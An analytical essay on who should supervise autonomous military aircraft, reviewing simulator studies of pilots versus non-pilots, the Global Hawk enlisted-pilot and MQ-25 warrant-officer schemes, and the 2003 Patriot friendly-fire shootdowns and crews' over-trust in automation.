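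The aircraft started about three degrees off course and would miss the next waypoint by 0.8 miles unless someone corrected it. Every pilot who was steering made the correction, but several non-pilots did not. On the second leg, several non-pilots again made no corrections after choosing a heading at the turn. The pilots stayed significantly closer to the route on both legs, and on the second they were more accurate than the software, which used a crude rule for when to turn.

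Williams had not expected this and doubted that only the pilots had noticed the drift, since a box on the screen showed the distance from the route. Perhaps the pilots had learned from flying that holding a course takes constant small corrections. If so, they were using a habit of checking and correcting, which is closer to aeronautical knowledge than to flying skill.

### Watching for traffic and faults

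Williams also asked participants to call out any aircraft that came within five miles and 1,000 feet of their own. Pilots did no better than non-pilots, and one person in each group missed an aircraft. The pilot who missed one had zoomed the map in to one mile to follow the route more exactly, so the other aircraft was off the screen.

Flying experience made no difference to how people responded when the engine failed, but sound did. A quarter of those who had only a visual warning did not respond within five seconds, while everyone who had an alarm and engine noise responded in time.

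The pilots may have been quicker to act on a subtler fault. When the heading control failed, the aircraft drifted slowly off its assigned heading, and a warning appeared once it was ten degrees off. Three of the eight pilots who worked without sound pressed the recovery button before the warning. No non-pilot did, and neither did any pilot who was expecting an alarm. Supervisors of a CCA also need to notice when the aircraft is not doing what they asked.

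The numbers are very small, however. Even if flying experience were irrelevant, all three early responders in the group without sound would be pilots about one time in ten. Williams also saw people in both groups place the cursor over the button and wait for the warning. Some non-pilots had therefore noticed the fault, and the difference may be that pilots were more willing to act before the computer confirmed it.

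*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) added a third background, air traffic control. The participants were 24 students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, eight each from flight training, air traffic control and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The human factors students served as the baseline. A simulated drone flew itself between waypoints and photographed ground vehicles. Software marked vehicles as threats with 80 per cent reliability, and the students had to correct its mistakes. They also had to deal with intruding aircraft and a status light that sometimes changed from green to yellow or red.

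| Average result | Flight students | Air traffic control students | Human factors students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 97.5% | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| Time per image | 4.1 seconds | 3.3 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Time to deal with a status warning | 8.6 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time to deal with an intruder | 8.9 seconds | 6.3 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Workload rating (higher means harder) | 26.9 | 45.9 | 41.8 |

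None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in workload came closest. The flight students rated their workload lowest, and Reynolds suggests that they were comparing the task with flying a real aircraft. The two fastest students overall were the only heavy gamers in the study.

With eight people in each group, the study had less than an even chance, by Reynolds's calculation, of detecting a difference in accuracy as large as the one observed. The task was also too easy. Students could usually identify a threat by its colour at first glance, and they cleared an intruder by clicking on it and typing a code. Reynolds concluded that they had been responding to events more than solving problems, so they had little need for what they had learned in their courses.

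*Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress* also reports an advantage for gamers. Among 101 participants supervising several simulated drones at once, those with more gaming expertise did better on a demanding part of a surveillance task. The study is much larger than the others, but it measured gaming experience, not flying experience, so it supports recruiting gamers without showing that they would do better than pilots.

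### Decisions and emergencies

Supervisors also have to know when to trust their own judgement over the software's. In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) had 60 people supervise a simulated civilian cargo flight and make 21 decisions at three levels of danger. The participants were professional pilots, private pilots, gamers and a control group. The researchers measured their accuracy, their confidence, and whether they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

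Professional pilots and gamers were the most confident, according to the University of Liverpool's announcement of the results. The gamers' confidence still tracked their accuracy as the danger rose, and they were less overconfident overall. Wheatcroft suggested that gamers could be a useful source of operators. These findings do not mean that the gamers made better decisions, since a person can often be wrong and know it. Big Think's *Your Video Gaming Skills Could Earn Big Bucks in This Industry* reports that accuracy and confidence both fell as the danger increased.

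Every group was more confident in decisions the aircraft handled than in those where a person intervened. If that carries over to military aircraft, supervisors of any background may be reluctant to step in. Whether that reluctance would be a mistake depends on how often the software is right, which an experiment on confidence alone doesn't measure.

An Air Force review of real mishaps, which Aviation Today also describes, found that experienced military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators with no flight training. This fits the laboratory results, but the two groups generally flew different drones.

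Only one of the experiments included an emergency that participants had to handle. Cuevas, Kendrick and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating UAS Operator Characteristics Influencing Mission Success*, recruited 18 men from a university drone programme and paired them into crews of one pilot and one sensor operator. Each crew flew a simulated drone to a harbour, found and identified a ship, and returned to base. Along the way, an emergency such as an oil leak or engine failure forced the crew to change its plan. Trained observers scored the crews against a checklist of what a good crew would do. The analysis covered eight of the nine crews.

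Students who had flown crewed aircraft did better at crew resource management, which means dividing up tasks, asking questions and settling disagreements within a crew. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This result is plausible because flight schools teach the skill. Flying experience had no significant link with problem solving, the crews' lowest-scoring category, with an average of 28 per cent. Students who had worked in more teams did better at problem solving, with a correlation of 0.47, and those who played more first-person shooters did better at keeping track of where they were.

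Practice in the drone simulator outside class was associated with worse task management. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that students gained little from practising without an instructor to correct them. They may be right, but the result could also be due to chance, because the study looked for many relationships in very few people. The questionnaire had more than a dozen items on background, and the researchers reported scores in six categories of performance. If they tested every pairing, about four significant results would be expected by chance alone, and they found eight. The checklist also had a category covering replanning, the skill most relevant to supervising an autonomous aircraft, but the published results give no scores for it.

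None of these experiments measured tactical judgement as a CCA supervisor would use it. The war game that McKinley and colleagues used came closest, but it rewarded speed. Reynolds's students had to separate threats from harmless vehicles, and some of them said that when in doubt they would not risk targeting a friendly one. That is a tactical consideration, but the experiment scored their choices as right or wrong by the vehicle's colour. No participant had to choose between attacking a target and suppressing the air defences around it, or work out what a commander would want after the plan had failed.

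### Whether automation removes the pilots' advantage

Williams found that pilots steered more accurately than non-pilots when participants set the headings themselves, but the groups did not differ when software set them. Automation can therefore remove pilots' advantage in a task it takes over, although this result was almost inevitable because nobody in the automatic mode was steering. The pilots had no clear advantage in either mode at the remaining tasks, such as watching for traffic.

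Reynolds tried to test the same idea with two ways of sharing work between a person and a computer. Under "management by consent", the software did nothing with an image until the student approved. Under "management by exception", it went ahead after 15 seconds unless the student stepped in. Reynolds expected the three groups to respond differently to the two modes, but found no sign of it. However, the students usually dealt with an image in about four seconds, and none let the software process more than one. The two modes were therefore the same in practice, and the experiment could not show what happens when people leave more to the machine.

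In both studies, even the more automated mode was much simpler than a CCA. Williams's software followed a line on a map, Reynolds's marked vehicles in pictures, and neither was an agent. No published study appears to have compared pilots with non-pilots at supervising an agent, let alone at several levels of autonomy. The 2026 review relies on the experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues, then almost nine years old, for evidence of who is suited to supervising automation in flight. According to the review, fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 97,000 publications on drones since 2000 dealt with human factors.

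It is therefore unclear whether pilots would keep an advantage with a CCA. The software holds the course, so their habit of correcting a heading would matter less. But their apparent readiness to act on a drift before any warning could be more useful, because an agent may do something unwise even when no part of the aircraft has failed.

### What people in the job say it requires

Another approach is job analysis, in which researchers ask experienced people which abilities their work depends on. Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, compared two such analyses for the US Navy, one of drone operators and one of student pilots in their first phase of flight training. Experts had rated each ability or trait from 1 to 5, and those that averaged more than 4 counted as important. There were 42 of these for drone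 operators and 67 for pilots.

Of the 42 that mattered for drones, 38 were also on the pilots' list, including decision-making, handling emergencies, setting priorities and coping with stress. The other four were written expression, interpersonal skills, organisation and technical troubleshooting. Hand-eye coordination, depth perception and precise control appeared only on the pilots' list. So did navigation and spatial orientation, which surprised Pagan and colleagues. They suggest that drone operators work mainly from flat maps and sensor displays and have less need to picture the aircraft in three dimensions.

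Pagan and colleagues concluded that pilots may not be the best people for the job, but their own figures hardly support this. A pilot would have nearly everything on the drone list, plus some skills that the job doesn't use. They argue that those extra skills could get in the way, and they cite the Predator, which pilots flew and which had a higher rate of mishaps involving human factors than drones flown by enlisted personnel. But those fleets differed in much more than who flew them. Cost is a better argument, because by one estimate they quote, training a Navy pilot for drones costs about $1 million, compared with about $347,000 for an enlisted Shadow operator.

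The Navy comparison also provides little evidence about aeronautical knowledge. The analysis of student pilots was meant to improve a selection test, so it left out anything students would learn in training. Pagan and colleagues add that the raters' own training may explain some of the differences.

In *Annotated Bibliography (1990–2019)*, Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021) reviewed 88 studies and official documents for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They found that drone operators may need less hand and foot coordination than pilots, but a similar understanding of aerodynamics and aircraft systems. Operators also needed to know about airspace, charts, preflight procedures and landing. One of the works they summarise, a 2016 review by Carretta and colleagues, found no difference between the two jobs in the required knowledge of threats and the procedures for engaging them.

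In these analyses, only flying skill is consistently rated less important for drone operators than for pilots. Aeronautical and tactical knowledge are about as important for both. Technical troubleshooting is the closest item on the Navy's list to agent knowledge. But the Navy's drone ratings date from 2012, when operators were not yet supervising agents. The FAA's *UAS Air Carrier Operations Survey* notes that automation continues to change operators' roles, so a similar survey of CCA crews could produce a different list.

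### Who becomes a pilot, and what a short test leaves out

Even a clear difference between pilots and non-pilots would not prove that flying lessons had caused it. People choose to become pilots, and armed forces then reject many of them on medical and aptitude grounds. Those who finish training may have been more attentive or conscientious before they started. Williams raised this problem and could not say whether training or personality explained the pilots' better steering. The pilots were also almost five years older on average, and 12 of the 16 were men, compared with seven of the non-pilots. Gamers are self-selected too, so their good results may not mean that playing games would improve anybody else.

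Torrence and colleagues describe a study by Barron and colleagues that shows how much such traits can matter. It followed drone pilots' performance ratings for three years. Aptitudes such as perceptual speed were related to the ratings in the first year, but no aptitude measure predicted performance over the whole period. Two personality traits, conscientiousness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions), did predict it. An employer could easily attribute pilots' good performance after three years to their flying hours when it came from their temperament.

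The Air Force's comparisons only partly solve this problem. The service screens candidates for drone and crewed-aircraft training in similar ways, so the 18X students and pilot-school graduates whom a squadron compared in 2014 were more alike than Williams's two groups. But they were not randomly assigned to their courses.

The short simulator sessions are a second problem, because those who favour pilots often say that experience counts most in a rare emergency that the checklist does not fit. In Williams's experiment, participants met four failures in 40 minutes. They knew what kinds of failure to expect, and they fixed each one by pressing the button beside the affected reading. In fiscal 2011, Air Force drones had one severe mishap for about every 26,000 flight hours. Crews deal with many lesser emergencies that never become mishaps, but they still wait far longer for something to go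 wrong than any of these participants did. Williams found no sign that automation made people less watchful, but suggested that the flight may have been too short or too simple to reveal such an effect.

A better experiment would recruit people who had never flown and randomly assign half of them to flying lessons. The other half would spend the same time studying tactics or the software. Everyone would then supervise the same autonomous aircraft through many uneventful hours, until the aircraft did something that no alarm was designed to detect. This would be slow and expensive. The closest the Air Force has come was when it doubled flying hours for its early drone students, but that was not a controlled trial.

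## Global Hawk and MQ-25: flight school for aircraft steered by computer commands

Operators steer the Global Hawk and the MQ-25 Stingray, a tanker that the US Navy is buying for its aircraft carriers, by giving commands to a computer instead of using a stick. The Air Force nevertheless had its Global Hawk students fly a light aircraft alone, and the Navy puts its MQ-25 operators through more than a year of flight training. These lessons must have a purpose other than teaching operators to land the aircraft by hand.

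### What the operator still decides

According to The War Zone's *Enlisted Pilots Operating Global Hawk Drones Could Soon Be A Thing Of The Past*, a master sergeant who flew the RQ-4 Global Hawk in 2019 described the pilot's responsibility as "safe and legal operation of the RQ-4 in international and national airspace", which does not mention steering.

Much of the work comes from changes to the plan. Sensor operators at a California test unit told Ball for *Enlisted members bring operational experience to Global Vigilance CTF* (2016) that commanders often sent the aircraft after targets that an earlier mission had missed because of weather, altitude restrictions or a lack of endurance. The pilot then has to work out whether the Global Hawk can do better, given its fuel, the weather on the way and the airspace it would cross. The pilot also has to check the terrain, because a diversion takes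 the aircraft off its scripted route. Crews could spend two hours on a mission in one part of the world, then walk to another shelter and take over a mission on the other side of the world.

The MQ-25 looks similar from the control station. *U.S. Navy's MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight* (Satam, 2026) reports that on the second flight, which Boeing announced in July 2026, software managed the engine, guidance and flight controls while operators gave commands from the ground. But the MQ-25's job brings it much closer to other people. It has to move around a crowded flight deck, and in the air it trails a hose that a fighter pilot flies up behind and plugs into. Somebody has to make sure the tanker is in the right place at the right time, with enough fuel to give away and still get back to the ship. The U.S. Navy's recruiting page, *Air Vehicle Pilot*, says operators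 will also write tactics and procedures for uncrewed aircraft. The page does not specify whether the operator or the software would break off a refuelling that was going wrong.

### Sergeants take the officers' course

In December 2015 the Air Force announced that enlisted airmen could fly the Global Hawk, which is unarmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Enlisted drone pilots coming* describes the decision as a way to relieve the shortage of drone pilots. The service had not let enlisted airmen fly its aircraft since the Second World War. It chose the Global Hawk because that was its most stable drone community, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF selects first enlisted Airmen for Global Hawk pilot training*. Applicants had to be able to serve six more years after the course, and at first they also had to be enlisted aircrew already. In August 2016 the Air Force opened the program to every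 enlisted specialty.

Enlisted students took the same course as officers, in the same classes. They began in Pueblo, Colorado, where each flew a DA-20 light aircraft solo. At Randolph Air Force Base they spent about four months on instrument flying and the basics of operating drones, then moved to Beale Air Force Base in California to qualify on the Global Hawk. The programme usually took about a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Enlisted Solo Flights in 60 Years*.

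The U.S. Air Force's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Enlisted Pilot Career Field Education and Training Plan* (2018) lists the knowledge an enlisted pilot must have: theory of flight, air navigation, meteorology, flying directives, aircraft operating procedures and mission tactics. Most of this is aeronautical knowledge. The list has no separate entry for software, although lessons on operating procedures presumably cover some of what the aircraft will do by itself.

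The first three enlisted students graduated in May 2017, in a class of mostly recent college graduates. Martin reported in *First group of enlisted Airmen complete RPA training program* that one of the three, a master sergeant, finished in the top 10 per cent academically and shared top honours with a second lieutenant. Another graduate found instrument flying the hardest part. In September 2019 an all-enlisted crew launched and recovered a Global Hawk in the United Arab Emirates. Chief Master Sgt. JoAnne Bass, the service's most senior enlisted leader, later called the enlisted pilots "masterful".

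These are good signs, but the Air Force does not appear to have published a comparison of how enlisted pilots and officers performed on operations. The students were also far from typical. More than 800 airmen applied for a scheme meant for no more than about 100 pilots, and one of the first three graduates had already been a Global Hawk sensor operator. Enlisted students took the same course as officers, so the scheme suggests that a Global Hawk pilot does not need an officer's commission, but it provides no evidence on whether the pilot needs flying lessons.

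The Air Force had hoped that enlisted pilots would do about 70 per cent of the daily Global Hawk flying by 2020. It trained about 75 of the 100 enlisted pilots it had planned. In November 2021 Bass and Gen. Charles Brown, the chief of staff, wrote to the pilots about winding down the scheme. The Air Force wanted to retire most of its Global Hawks because it believed modern air defences could shoot them down.

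The letter offered the pilots a route to a commission or a move to other enlisted work. Many then had their applications refused or learned they were too senior for the jobs on offer, according to Air Force Times' *Plan to give enlisted pilots new jobs back on track after complaints* (2022). Bass promised to restore the original offer. By then the service had cut the Global Hawk fleet from 36 to 10 and planned to retire the rest in 2027. It was still flying some in June 2026, when it moved its Guam-based aircraft permanently to Japan, according to Satam's *Guam's RQ-4B Global Hawks Permanently Relocate to Yokota Air Base* (2026).

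The Air Force needed fewer Global Hawk pilots because the fleet was shrinking, but that does not explain why sergeants who wanted to keep flying drones had to become officers first. The sergeants had taken the same undergraduate course as Reaper pilots, and the Air Force had been short of Reaper pilots for years.

### Patterson's path to air mission command

In *Enlisted RPA Pilots*, Patterson (2017) proposed a way for the Air Force to use sergeants as drone pilots without making them commanders. Patterson, a lieutenant colonel in the Arizona Air National Guard with more than 3,000 hours of drone operations, did not address whether the Air Force should use sergeants as pilots at all.

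The argument starts from the premise that enlisted airmen can do highly skilled work, but a commissioned officer must keep the final authority and answer for the result. These roles are hard to separate in a Reaper's control station because Air Force rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, regardless of rank. A sergeant who replaces the officer at the controls takes on the command decisions too. Patterson cites David Blair, a Georgetown professor and drone pilot, who foresaw an awkward situation in which a lieutenant flying one drone might be able to make a decision that someone else had to make for a technical sergeant in the next control station.

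Patterson then imagines the Reaper 15 to 20 years in the future, flying almost entirely by itself and releasing and recovering small drones in the air. One officer, the mission commander, directs a group of these aircraft. The mission commander is not a pilot, because the aircraft fly themselves, and concentrates on carrying out the commander's intent and on decisions such as when to use weapons. Enlisted airmen monitor the health of the aircraft, keep communications secure, obtain airspace clearances and move drones in and out of the group.

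The transition would start with enlisted pilots, who would take the same training as officers and do most of the flying on existing Reapers. One officer, the mission commander, would command several crews, three in Patterson's example, and fly only enough to stay proficient. The change would need no new hardware, and it would give officers years of practice at commanding aircraft that somebody else was flying. As software took over from the enlisted pilots, the mission commander's job would change much less. Later, mission commanders could direct crews at other bases, so the Air Force could assign them by mission rather than by location.

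Patterson conceded that the officers then flying drones were probably not ready for this. The Air Force had no tactics for a drone mission commander and no rule that gave the commander some of the pilot's authority. Patterson wanted war games and flight tests to work these out.

The premise about officers is the weakest part of the argument. Patterson calls it a simplified assertion, and the Air Force did not follow it with the Global Hawk. The service's 2018 training plan lists commanding the crew among an enlisted pilot's duties, which may have been easier to accept because the aircraft is unarmed. The rest of the argument does not depend on rank. Flying an aircraft and commanding its mission are different jobs, and the Reaper's pilot does both mainly because one person could handle them.

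Patterson also does not explain where the future mission commander would learn about aviation. During the transition the officers are all trained pilots, but by the end they are not. The enlisted airmen would deal with airspace and failing aircraft, so they would need much of what flight school teaches, and the officer would have to rely on their advice. The Army did the opposite with its early drones, when it wanted the person managing the mission to have a rated aviator's knowledge.

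### The Navy's air vehicle pilots

The Navy also separated operating from commanding, but in a different way. In December 2020 it created a warrant officer specialty for MQ-25 operators. Warrant officers rank below other officers and usually spend their careers as technical experts. The Navy first called these operators aerial vehicle operators and now calls them air vehicle pilots. It planned to increase their number to about 450 over six to ten years, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Announces Aerial Vehicle Operator Warrant Officer Specialty* (2020).

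Most recruits come directly from civilian life, and enlisted sailors can also apply. They need an associate's degree, which normally takes two years of college. After 13 weeks at Officer Candidate School in Rhode Island, they train for 15 to 18 months at Pensacola, Florida. They first complete basic flight training and receive their own version of the Navy's gold wings, then move on to advanced training on the MQ-25.

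The Navy says on its recruiting page that this flight training mirrors that of conventional aviators, but it said in an earlier fact sheet that recruits will not have to take the traditional route. The difference may be one of emphasis. The Navy stresses safety of flight, technical proficiency and refuelling for air vehicle pilots. Conventional student pilots also learn aerobatics and formation flying, according to McCoy, the admiral in charge of the Navy's air training, in *Naval Air Training Command*. According to the fact sheet, the drone course is only slightly shorter than an aviator's.

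According to the same fact sheet, the Navy did not borrow pilots from other aircraft because operating from a carrier is complex enough to require specialists. This reason is puzzling on its own, because the Navy's fighter pilots already know carriers very well. The stronger reason is that warrant officers can serve one tour after another as operators, so the Navy would avoid the turnover that the Air Force had with borrowed drone pilots. Capt. Christopher Wood, who managed the Navy's aviation officers, explained in 2020 that conventional aviators must keep moving to jobs with broader tactical and leadership duties to be promoted.

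Yet air vehicle pilots will not run their own squadrons. The Navy reserves the commanding officer, executive officer and department head posts for aviators and flight officers from other types of aircraft, who are supposed to bring leadership and wider aviation experience. A warrant officer could spend 20 years on the MQ-25 and still work for someone who recently arrived from a fighter squadron. The Navy also planned to mix conventional aviators with the new warrant officers on the first three or four deployments.

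This separates careers more than it separates decisions in flight. Patterson's officer would direct aircraft during a mission, whereas a squadron commander is responsible for people, training and standards. The Navy's rule does not establish who would tell an MQ-25 operator to divert, or whether the operator could refuse.

The Navy established the specialty well before the aircraft was ready. It expected the MQ-25 to join the fleet in 2024, but the first one built for the service did not fly until 25 April 2026. Navy and Boeing air vehicle pilots controlled that two-hour flight from a ground station in Illinois, according to DVIDS's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026). In May the Navy approved production in small batches, starting with three aircraft.

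The ships are further along. In March 2026 the USS Theodore Roosevelt became the first carrier with a fully operational control centre for the aircraft, according to Barrett's *USS Theodore Roosevelt becomes first carrier with built-in Unmanned Air Warfare Center* (2026). Another carrier, the USS Ronald Reagan, was at sea when it controlled an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). In November Boeing and the Navy were preparing to send the MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*. A carrier had already taken Boeing's own demonstrator aboard in June.

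The Navy had planned to take its first applications in fiscal 2022 and was still recruiting, with a selection board scheduled for the week of 19 October 2026. Anyone who joined in fiscal 2022 and trained on schedule would have finished roughly two years before the Navy's first MQ-25A flew, a long time to keep a new skill fresh without the aircraft. The timing also means there is no operational record yet to show whether the Navy chose and trained the right people.

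### Which reasons for flight school would outlast more automation

Status is part of the reason for flight school. In *Air Force opens door for select few from the enlisted ranks* (Roza, 2021), Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives three explanations for why Air Force pilots are officers: the legal authority to make grave decisions alone, the cost of training, and tradition. The authority argument is weaker for an unarmed aircraft whose crew is in constant touch with headquarters. The cost argument is also weak when the course lasts a year and the sergeants owe six years of service afterwards, which leaves tradition. Roza also quotes an officer who told researchers that pilot wings were known as a "universal management badge".

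Wings may help a service recruit operators and persuade fighter pilots to listen to them, but they don't help an operator decide whether to divert around a storm. The status that wings confer could survive any amount of automation because it doesn't depend on what the operator does.

Airspace law is a firmer reason for this training. The Global Hawk graduates were instrument-qualified pilots with FAA certification to fly in national and international airspace, and regulators had long tied such qualifications to the airspace an aircraft uses. That requirement does not depend on how the operator controls the aircraft, so better software would not remove it, but a regulator could change it or accept a different course. The law also explains the instrument training better than it explains the solo flight in a DA-20.

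Emergencies are a reason to teach aeronautical knowledge, but not hand flying. A Global Hawk pilot must understand hazards such as icing, but cannot fly the aircraft by hand to save it. In future, software will probably handle more of the common failures, leaving the operator to handle the unforeseen ones that concerned Bainbridge.

It is less clear that the operator has to learn this in a real aircraft. The best evidence that flying hours help comes from the Air Force's first drone students without pilot training, who went on to fly Predators and Reapers, which crews landed by hand. Some of that benefit may not carry over to an aircraft that lands itself.

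The need to work with people who fly may last longest, especially on the MQ-25. A fighter pilot who is short of fuel has to be able to trust what the tanker's operator says, and the operator has to understand what the pilot is asking for and how urgently. They would still need a common language if the tanker became more autonomous, as long as a person was aboard the aircraft taking the fuel. Flight school may help, since flying experience was associated with better teamwork in the simulator study by Cuevas and colleagues. But air traffic controllers learn to talk to pilots without qualifying as pilots, and warrant officers might learn just as much by serving beside conventional aviators on the first deployments.

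## Patriot crews and airline pilots: expertise when the machine does the routine work

Armed forces send drone operators to flight school partly to prepare them for the rare occasions when the software gets something wrong. Crews of the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles, have faced such errors in combat. They are soldiers rather than pilots, and they supervise a computer that classifies what the radar detects and can fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

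### How the crew and the computer share the work

Three soldiers sit in a Patriot battery's control station: an officer, an assistant and a communications operator. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it and displays a symbol on the screen. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

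*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. He considered the mode unsuitable for Patriot because Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. The mode was also nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence the computer's actions.

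The Army at first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to work through each engagement. According to Hawley, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot, then staffed it with less experienced crews and trained them less. He warned about the risks in a 1992 working paper, but it had no effect.

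### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so.

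*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

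The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had failed, most likely from a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery could not check for the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq because it did not have those codes loaded, though a transponder without power might not have replied to that challenge either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that software was in charge.

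If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had covered generic threats, with little on false alarms or on Iraq's own weapons. Waiting was also dangerous, because if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have hit the battery.

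The US investigation found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). FlightGlobal described the crew as newly trained, while the British inquiry called them fully trained. Both may be accurate, since a crew can complete all the required training and still have very little experience.

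### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, flying back to an aircraft carrier. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery itself. The command post ordered two missiles launched, and they killed Lt. Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets. Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, later found that the matching reports had made operators in all three places "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds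 U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

In Hawley's different account of the ending, the tactical director at the command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire. The track came from electromagnetic interference, not a ballistic missile. When the interceptor neared the supposed target and switched on its seeker, it detected the F/A-18 instead.

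An order to launch is hard to reconcile with an order that caused a launch by accident. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and Central Command later said no discipline was warranted. If Hawley's version is right, the second look failed because the person taking it did not know what the machine would do next.

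The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews seldom have time to request permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles for it to stop.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss in Texas, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was also worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation", according to *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). Hawley's laboratory spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews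 train.

Hawley, like Bainbridge, thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. His main criticism is that the crews had little to draw on when something did happen. Training concentrated on getting them certified for duty, and the Army's own board of inquiry criticised it for putting "rote drills" ahead of critical thinking. People supervise software like Patriot's because it handles unusual or ambiguous tracks badly. Soldiers who have practised only set sequences also struggle with those tracks, so they add little protection where it is most needed.

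In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that one crew set its battery to automatic and left it unsupervised while they took cover, and it targeted an American F-16 that the radar had misidentified. The article also describes an Army briefing on lessons from the war, which found that some older skills had "atrophied". For 12 years the officers in Patriot control stations had trained mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their ability to keep track of aircraft.

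Hawley had predicted this kind of accident, so he is not neutral, but others came to similar conclusions about trust. The British inquiry listed firing doctrine and crew training among eight contributory factors. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not the war they were in. This evidence suggests that operators over-trusted the software more because of their training than because of individual failings.

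The board's figures also show why the trust seemed reasonable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for about every 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in the whole war, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so almost a fifth of Patriot's targets were friendly. A crew that knows only the rate per sortie will be too confident that a missile symbol is a real missile, because real missiles were far rarer than friendly aircraft.

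### Equipment faults and missing links

The first problem on the Defense Science Board's list was the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. It had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. About 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely fault could cause a disaster. Air defence systems also shared much less information than people assumed, which left a battery "very much alone".

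False tracks are another explanation. *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, by Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that when two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, they can generate a "ghost" target where nothing is flying. This is a guess, though it fits Hawley's reference to interference. If it is right, the two batteries' reports on the F/A-18 did not confirm each other, because their radars could have produced the false missile together.

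Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. Ding argues that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk in four cases, including the 2003 shootdowns, although human error played a part. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon fixes its requirements early and leaves most of the serious testing until it is too late to change the design.

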